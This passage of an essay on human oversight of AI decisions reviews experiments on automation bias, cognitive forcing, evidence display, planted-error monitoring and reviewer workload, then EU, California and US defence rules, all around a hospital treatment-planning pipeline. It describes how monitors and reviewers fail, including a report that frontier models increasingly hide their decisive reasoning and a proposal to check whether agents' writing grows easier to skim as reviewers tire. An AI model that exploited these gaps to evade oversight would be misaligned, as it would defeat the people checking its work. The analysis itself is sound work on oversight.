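One reply to Green is that people do sometimes catch errors, and even a poor reviewer stops some mistakes that would otherwise go through. Green himself discusses child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of the errors of a tool that scores the risk to children. He can accept this reply because he doesn't propose leaving algorithms to decide alone. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and win public approval before it starts.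 If the system violates fundamental rights, he would forbid it with or without a reviewer. A hospital could gather similar evidence by planting errors in practice cases to see whether clinicians catch them before it relies on their signatures.

The better reply is that there are reasons to give a person a decision besides catching errors. A pharmacist who never notices a wrong dose has failed at the job, and a hospital that relies on her to catch one is mistaken. But the patient has the right to choose between chemotherapy and comfort care because it is her life, not because she can correct the pipeline's forecasts, so no experiment on missed errors could show that she should lose that right. Green's warning still applies to how the hospital uses her consent. If the pipeline mentions only chemotherapy, her agreement can make a poor process look respectable, just as an official's approval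 can. The hospital would need evidence that patients saw both options and that treatment changed when their answers did.

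## What helps a human reviewer judge well?

Reviewers miss errors for different reasons, so a remedy that helps one may not help another. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argued that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if four conditions hold. The person needs causal power (the ability to change what the system does or its effects), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation, including which action would help), self-control (the ability to choose that action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce risk).

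A clinician can meet any three of these conditions and still fail to stop a bad treatment plan. If the pipeline has already given the patient the drugs by the time the clinician sees the plan, rejecting it changes nothing, however informed, alert and conscientious he is. If the records agent has left out the nurse's note, he can stop the plan but has no reason to. At the end of a night shift, he may have the note on his screen and fail to take it in. And if his department rewards him for clearing his queue by noon, he may read the note and approve the plan anyway.

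Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much of each condition is enough, because that depends on the setting. Their definition is therefore more useful for identifying what a reviewer lacks than for predicting how many errors the reviewer will catch. The conditions can also affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, people who had no meaningful choice felt less connected to its crash and less knowledgeable about the situation. Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so it would be unfair to blame a reviewer who lacked one of them.

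### Making people think first

The best-known remedy, called cognitive forcing, is to make reviewers think for themselves before they can accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three quarters of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others, depending on the version, had to decide first and could then revise their answer, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

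| People who chose the right ingredient to replace | Without AI | Suggestion shown immediately | With cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from 64 to 48 per cent. Even with forcing, people did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

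Forcing also did not raise overall accuracy. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, people were right about 67 per cent of the time with forcing and 72 per cent without it. That difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, it matters more as the AI improves. If the AI erred in 2 per cent of cases, forcing would turn about thirteen correct answers into wrong ones for each additional AI error that people corrected. A hospital might accept that trade-off for chemotherapy doses but not for scan appointments.

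People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted and liked the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a hospital shouldn't choose a design by asking clinicians which one they prefer.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested ways to make people think harder about the plans an AI presents before it starts work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted an error in three of them. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, without reporting a heavier mental load. It did significantly better than the what-if group, but not than the group with no questions.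 Participants still rated the what-if questions as more helpful.

This is weak support for friction in general. The paper's adjusted analysis also ranks the groups in the opposite order, although the paper reports the result as consistent. This may be a labelling error. But the type of question seems to matter. In the hospital, a clinician who had to say what the plan assumes about the value of a month on a ward would at least have to think about the patient's wishes.

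### Evidence without a verdict

Friction gives a reviewer time to think but no new information. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested which information helps. An AI with a search engine checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, and people recruited online then judged the sentences on which the AI was least confident. The main analysis covered 280 of these, of which the AI had judged only 60.5 per cent correctly. Different groups of people saw different parts of the AI's work, such as its search results, quotations from sources, reasoning, verdict and confidence.

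Of nine kinds of help, only search results with quotations raised accuracy overall. When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for those working alone. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence did not lower accuracy. People who also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence were right 84 per cent of the time when the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

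People who saw the AI's verdict with a confidence score still relied on it too much, even though the scores were fairly accurate and were low on these sentences. In the meal experiment, adding the AI's confidence to its explanation made no significant difference either. Sterz and colleagues describe a different way to express uncertainty, in which the AI gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set has only one answer, the system goes ahead with it, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. This has improved joint accuracy on some tasks. But when the choice belongs to the patient, a hospital could not go ahead just because the set has only one answer.

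The benefit of showing evidence also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, those working alone judged 82.7 per cent of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1 per cent in the first round. Seeing evidence no longer helped reviewers on the hard sentences, and seeing the full set of reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers must keep adapting the help as reviewers improve.

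Practice may also explain part of the study's main result. The AI alone was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences. When people decided the 280 hard ones by majority vote, overall accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent, or 91.3 per cent if they saw the evidence. But the people who saw the evidence worked later, and some may have taken part before. In the final round, people without any help raised overall accuracy to 90.3 per cent.

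In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A reviewer who relies on the reasoning an AI writes down as it works may therefore find nothing wrong with it, because the decisive step is missing. Checking the conclusion against the original records is safer, though slower.

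### Help from a second AI

A second AI can look for flaws in the first one's work. Google DeepMind researchers recommend showing reviewers these critiques in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), but warn that people may always defer to an assistant that "spoon-feeds" them the answer with a persuasive explanation. Results so far are mixed. According to Jain and colleagues, the AI critic CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people with access to it did no better than the critic alone. If the same is true of a hospital's dose checks, the critic should be able to block a dose itself, because a person who only passes on its warnings adds delay without catching more errors.

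Some reviewers already have an opinion when they receive critiques or other help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this problem in scalable oversight, where people supervise AI systems more capable than they are, often with AI help. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75 per cent of the questions. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban (an artificial language), so few participants knew the answers.

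In the first study, 192 people answered questions, discussed them with an AI and answered again. Half first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. Accuracy rose from about 55 to 71 per cent, still below the 75 per cent people would have got by copying the AI. The arguments for both sides helped when the AI was wrong but did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question searching the web for evidence. After searching, they were surer of GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Half of them also had a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4 to help them check its work. They scored 73 per cent, and those without the list scored 74 per cent. Overall, the participants were slightly less accurate than GPT-4.

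One of the paper's examples suggests why checking can mislead. Participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", which differed in one word. GPT-4 suggested looking up that word, but also checking the phrase for "At the funeral, I", which was the same in both translations. Confirming that phrase could not show which translation was right, but it could make GPT-4 seem more reliable.

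A reviewer who overestimates how much each true claim supports an AI's answer can quickly become overconfident. Suppose he starts out 75 per cent sure that the answer is right, then checks three of its supporting claims and finds them all true. If such claims are true 90 per cent of the time in right answers and 80 per cent of the time in wrong ones, he should now be 81 per cent sure. If he instead treats each true claim as twice as likely in a right answer as in a wrong one, he will be 96 per cent sure. A clinician reviewing a plan for chemotherapy can make the same mistake by confirming the diagnosis, the scan and the blood tests and counting them as support for the plan, when all three would be the same if it recommended comfort care. He would learn more by looking for facts that favour one treatment over the other, such as the nurse's note.

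Recchia and colleagues point out that a reviewer who can guess the AI's answer may lean towards it without having seen it. Hiding the answer until he has made up his own mind may therefore not be enough. Better motivation may not be enough either. Some of the freelancers earned $15 for each correct answer and still became surer of wrong ones. They wanted to answer correctly but lacked the knowledge to tell useful evidence from irrelevant confirmation. A comparison group of ten people who searched the web without AI help scored 73 per cent, about the same as the 106 freelancers. Two of the ten scored higher than every freelancer, but the group was too small to show that working without AI was the reason.

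### Planting errors on purpose

To find out whether any of these remedies works for its own staff, a hospital has to know where the errors are. Mitchell and colleagues, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output and counting how many the overseer catches. They cite research on airport security, where screeners look for simulated threats inserted into X-ray images of baggage. Anthropic's August 2026 study used the same method to measure how often testers refused a dangerous command.

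Measuring a clinician's catch rate precisely takes a long time. If he catches 15 of 20 planted errors, his true catch rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 91 per cent. If he signs forty plans a day and the hospital plants an error in one plan in a hundred, it will need ten working weeks to show him twenty errors. Planting more would be faster, but would also teach him to expect errors more often than they occur. The hospital also has to count the sound plans he rejects, since a clinician who rejected everything would catch every error. And it needs a reliable way to stop a plan with a planted error from reaching a patient if he approves it.

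Planted errors also let the hospital tell a clinician immediately when he has missed one. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, this kind of feedback and payment together helped. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted error could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining, which is reasonable, but they didn't test it.

They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to judge staff. Reviewers might then learn to spot the planted cases instead of reading plans more carefully. A high catch rate also shows only that reviewers catch the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. Wrong doses are easy to invent, but a hospital that never plants a plan that conflicts with a patient's recorded wishes will not learn whether reviewers notice such conflicts.

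### Rest, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues propose other remedies, many of them drawn from research on attention and older kinds of automation. They suggest compulsory breaks, moving people between tasks, and having experts regularly work without AI. They would also keep oversight away from anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved, and remove targets that reward speed. These last two concern reviewers' intentions, which better screens can't fix. The paper reports no experiment of its own on any of these remedies.

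The paper proposes two measures of its own. The first tracks whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, because a reviewer who no longer does so may have stopped reviewing. The second tracks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. Neither measure would prove that a reviewer had missed anything, so a hospital would need to compare each one with reviewers' results on planted errors.

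Some indirect evidence supports practising without AI. The fact-checkers' unaided accuracy rose by 7.6 percentage points between the first and last rounds, though less capable people may have dropped out, and many had practised with AI help in between. Studies conflict on whether doctors lose skills after using AI, so nobody knows how much unaided practice they need.

Practising without the AI can also lower accuracy. Suppose an AI is right on 90 per cent of routine cases and a clinician on 75 per cent. If the clinician decides one routine case in ten by himself, overall accuracy falls by 1.5 points. The hospital could avoid most of this loss by having him write down his own plan before he sees the AI's and then compare the two. He would still get practice, and the drawback would mainly be the extra time.

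### A hundred reviews an hour

Most reviewers lack time, and most of the ways to help them judge well make each review longer. If a pipeline sends a hospital 100 plans an hour and each review takes two minutes, each hour's plans take 200 minutes to review. That would require 3.3 people working without a break, so in practice the hospital would need at least four.

| Type of review | Time per case | People needed for 100 cases an hour | Share of cases one person can review |
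| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short review | 2 minutes | 3.3 | 30% |
| The same, after a 30-second wait | 2.5 minutes | 4.2 | 24% |
| Checking a hard sentence, at the rate of Jain and colleagues' participants | About 4 minutes | 7 | 14% |
| Searching for evidence, as in Recchia and colleagues' second study | About 20 minutes | 33 | 3% |

A hospital with one reviewer therefore has to choose between checking every plan briefly and checking some of them carefully. Suppose two of the 100 plans contain a serious error. If the reviewer spends 36 seconds on each plan and catches 15 per cent of errors, he catches an average of 0.3 errors an hour. If he spends two minutes on each of 30 randomly chosen plans and catches 60 per cent of the errors in them, he catches 0.36, barely more. But if software can select 30 plans that contain 80 per cent of the errors, he catches 0.96. The choice of plans matters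 more here than how carefully he reads them, and it also affects how many agents one person can oversee.

Using the AI's own confidence to choose which cases people review leaves many errors unexamined. In the study by Jain and colleagues, people received only 15 per cent of the sentences. The AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and by their figures it was confident about roughly 125 of those, so more than half of its errors would never have reached a person. A hospital that uses confidence to choose cases should also send reviewers a random sample of those the AI is confident about.

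Confidence does not indicate which cases depend on a patient's values, so the hospital should reserve time to talk to those patients before it divides the rest of its reviewers' attention.

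## Which decisions does the law reserve for people, and who answers for them?

Some rules require a person to take part in a decision, which limits hospitals' choice of where their reviewers spend their time. The table shows four such rules, which work quite differently. The last is a military policy rather than a law.

| Technique | Example | What it reserves for people | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
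| Duty to make oversight possible | EU AI Act, Article 14 | The ability to understand, override and stop a high-risk system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Right not to be subject to a solely automated decision | EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Decisions that seriously affect someone, with exceptions | May 2018 |
| Software may approve but not refuse | California's SB 1120 | Refusing, delaying or changing medical care on an insurer's behalf | January 2025 |
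| Standard of human judgment | US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate" judgment over the use of force | November 2012 |

None of the four gives the patient the right to choose between chemotherapy and comfort care. That right comes from older law on consent. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), for example, the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a recommended treatment and about any reasonable alternatives. The rule follows the criterion of value alignment, because whether a risk is material depends partly on what matters to the patient. A plan that mentioned only chemotherapy would probably not satisfy the rule, even if she signed it.

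### A duty to make oversight possible

The AI Act's duty covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit, and AI in many medical devices. Under the current text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons". The supplier has to enable the people in charge of oversight to:

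- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

The organisation that uses the system must then assign the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of this applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, so it is probably the one for the hospital's pipeline.

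Article 14 follows the criterion of severity, applying to systems that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk and to how much the system does alone. Nominal approval would mostly satisfy the article, because the overseer must be able to override the system but doesn't have to review its output. The supplier is not in breach if a clinician signs forty plans unread. The best legal argument against such a system is that the article requires that people can oversee it "effectively". If trained clinicians using the supplier's screen caught only 14 per cent of planted errors, the supplier would struggle to show that anyone could do so, although the article sets no minimum detection rate.

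The clause on automation bias is also weak. Recchia and colleagues told participants that the AI was sometimes wrong, and they still became more confident in its wrong answers.

One part of the article does require people to act. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by matching faces in a crowd to a list, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person independently catches 60 per cent of false matches, 16 per cent get past both, compared with 40 per cent for one person alone. If each catches only 13.6 per cent, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, 75 per cent get past both, compared with 86 per cent for one. National or EU law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to someone losing their freedom.

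### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, the organisation also needs the person's explicit consent to that use or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

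The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, known as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had assessed her, it told her the score and broadly how its method worked, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

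The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is low. On that basis, the CJEU held that the score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people in OQ's position would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank would have been the only decision-maker and only the scoring company could explain the score. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies, even if the person affected has not objected.

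In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the judges looked for real authority and disregarded formal authority. By the same reasoning, a treatment plan that clinicians almost always approve could count as the decision, whoever signs it. But this goes beyond the case, which concerned a score that one company sold to another.

It is also unclear how much reliance is too much, a question that a commentary on Mondaq raises. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with a low score. If it would have refused 90 of them without the score, because of their income and debts, the score changed five decisions. If it would have refused only 40, the score changed 55. The bank agrees with the score equally often in both cases, so its rate of agreement can't show how strongly it draws on the score. A hospital could measure how strongly its clinicians draw on the pipeline's recommendation by having them decide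 a sample of cases without seeing it.

Severity determines which decisions Article 22 covers. The safeguards are closer to the criterion of value alignment, because they let the person argue her case and object to the terms on which a company has judged her. Expertise plays little part, since software that predicts defaults better than any bank employee gets no exemption. After the SCHUFA judgment, nominal approval by the bank does not protect the company that supplies the score. But the person who intervenes at OQ's request could be just as perfunctory, because Article 22 doesn't specify how careful the review must be.

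### Software may approve, but only a person may refuse

American health insurers often decide in advance whether a treatment is medically necessary, and so whether they will pay for it. California enacted SB 1120 on 28 September 2024 to regulate the software they use for this (DLA Piper, 2024). Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field may determine medical necessity, and that person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

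The law also limits how long human review can take. The insurer normally has five business days to decide once it has the information it needs, and at most 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. If it refuses, its written notice to the patient's doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

The law's list of things software may not do doesn't include approving care. Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* likewise describes a ban on tools that deny, delay or modify care autonomously. On that reading, an insurer can let software approve requests by itself. Brown and Grimm (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, think a clinician must make every determination, including approvals. The wording gives them some support, because finding a treatment necessary is also a determination of medical necessity.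 But the same sentence refers back to an older rule that only a clinician may deny or modify a request. Other parts of the law imply that the insurer's non-clinical staff may approve one, so it would be odd if software could not.

The severity of errors explains better than expertise why the law treats refusals and approvals differently. The senator who proposed the bill stresses on his California Senate page that whoever refuses care should be competent to evaluate the clinical issues, but approving a treatment correctly takes as much medical knowledge as refusing one. Suppose that the software is wrong in 4 per cent of its refusals and 4 per cent of its approvals, that a reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors, and that each review costs 20. If a wrong refusal costs the patient 2,000, reviewing a refusal prevents an average loss of 48, which is more than the review costs. If a wrong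 approval costs 200, reviewing an approval prevents an average loss of only 4.80. Value alignment is another reason to review refusals, because an insurer saves money when it refuses care and so has less reason to look for its own wrong refusals.

This law requires the clinician to consider the patient's own record, so signing a refusal without reading that record would break the law. Proving a breach is harder, since a signature looks the same whether or not the clinician read the record. A log showing that one doctor signed a hundred refusals in an hour would help prove one.

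Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed similar laws in 2025. The technique suits decisions in which one answer does much less harm than the other. Approval isn't always the safe answer, because it can lead to unnecessary surgery, and the choice between chemotherapy and comfort care has no safe answer. A hospital could still apply the idea to the list of options by letting any agent add a treatment but only a clinician remove one.

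### "Appropriate" judgment over force

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government treats "appropriate" as a term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the kind of fighting. A commander can exercise judgment without manually controlling a weapon, by deciding when, where and why to use one that then selects its own targets.

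The directive mostly sets out a procedure. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for an urgent need. Testers must show that the weapon stays within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, and that if it cannot, it breaks off the engagement or asks an operator for input. A Pentagon official told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons.

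Such a standard exists because of severity, but expertise largely determines how much judgment is appropriate, since the reviews depend on how reliably the weapon performs. A nominal approval could satisfy the directive, and for some weapons nobody has to approve the individual target. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, and an operator who accepts a computer's suggestion in two seconds has arguably selected one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons could run autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of policy. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a wider definition that would cover both the drone that strikes targets and the software that combines sensor data and selects them. The SCHUFA judgment similarly considered the software that had shaped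 the final step.

The standard is now changing. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an updated directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, warning that a hurried revision could shorten testing or curtail commanders' judgment. In late July, Tan described the update as still pending.

Military planners had already revised their guidance on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a chapter on the future that envisages a shift from people starting actions ("in the loop") to AI starting them while people monitor it ("on the loop"). The guidance also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

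Congress may write a standard for human judgment into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Operators would need a way to intervene, a manual fallback and adequate monitoring data, and the military would have to keep records of how a system selected its targets. The draft also forbids the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, the only decision it reserves for people outright. In other respects, it encourages autonomous weapons. The bill's future was still uncertain in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

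Written standards also need people to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's 300 or more AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said the requirements didn't align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the office that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

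A supplier can also try to reserve decisions for people by contract. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Anthropic's argument about weapons was largely about expertise. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be needed. The company knows its models' faults better than its customer does, but unlike an elected government, it doesn't answer to voters for how the country fights.

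### Who takes the blame

Rules that require a person to take part in a decision also make that person easy to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which the public and the press blamed operators who had only limited control over an automated system. Elish calls these operators moral crumple zones because they absorbed the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs impact, though they protected the system's reputation rather than people.

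One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel led operators to believe that a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at that altitude lost control. The operators and pilots made mistakes, but other people had designed the panel, the automation and the training that made those mistakes likely.

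SB 1120's rule about naming the responsible professional helps a patient's doctor, who can telephone the person behind a refusal. But if the insurer gives that person 36 seconds per case, the doctor reaches someone who never had a fair chance to decide well. At least the law's penalties apply to the insurer. The AI Act and the GDPR also place their duties on organisations, so an individual reviewer is more exposed to public blame and professional discipline than to penalties under these laws.

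The person who makes a decision can also deserve responsibility for it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts and reports from his snipers and machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy, so he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two American soldiers. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. He could have waited, and he knew the people whose reports he trusted, so his position was very different from that of an operator with ten seconds to veto a computer's choice of target.

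Ramos argues that people should keep lethal decisions in close ground combat, where they have to infer intent from context. His own example only weakly supports this, because a trained officer with good information still made the wrong decision. He accepts that AI that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome, and that autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings such as the open ocean. His argument is stronger as an account of what it takes for someone to answer for a decision.

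### Meaningful human control

According to The Cove, an Australian Army site, British defence policy refers to "meaningful human control", and NATO's principles require clear human responsibility. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), defines meaningful human control more exactly, using two conditions.

The first is tracking, which means that the system's behaviour should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The second is tracing, which means that, for whatever the system does, at least one person involved in its design or use should understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

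A person pressing a button is neither necessary nor sufficient for control in this sense. The hospital could test tracking by running the pipeline twice for the same patient, with and without the nurse's note about the patient's dread of dying on a ward. If the plan is the same both times, the pipeline isn't tracking a reason that matters, even if the clinician signs the plan. Tracing fails if neither the clinician nor anyone on the hospital's committee knows that the forecasts leave out days at home.

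The account doesn't settle whose reasons the system should track. A pipeline could respond perfectly to a finance director's wish for shorter stays and still give patients cause to complain. For treatment decisions, the law on consent settles the question. The tracing condition is also hard to meet, because nobody fully understands how a large AI model will behave in new situations. One response is to limit the system to tasks on which somebody has tested it well enough to answer for the results. Another is to relax the condition, but then an executive could satisfy it by signing a form.

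### Accountability that follows the power to design

If control lies mostly in how people set up a system, the people who set it up should be accountable. By the earlier figures for a busy reviewer, a clinician with 36 seconds per plan misses 85 of every 100 serious errors, but would miss only 40 with two minutes. The manager who set the workload should answer for the 45 additional misses. If the hospital can blame the clinician for all 85, it saves the wages of extra reviewers, and the manager, the only person who could change the schedule, has no reason to change it.

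The clinician should still answer for ignoring the nurse's note if it was on his screen and he had time to read it. We can roughly divide the blame using Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. The hospital is responsible for whether he had the power, information and time to act, and he answers for what he did with them.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations share the design. The supplier of the prognosis agent may have trained it to predict only months of survival, and the hospital may have bought it knowing that. Each can say that the other could have changed it, much as SCHUFA pointed to the banks. In that case, the CJEU placed duties on the company that had produced the score and held the information needed to explain it. A hospital can similarly use its contracts to name who answers for the choice of measure, the records the agents may leave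 out and the reviewers' workload. A patient with a complaint can then approach someone able to change the pipeline, as well as the clinician who signed her plan.
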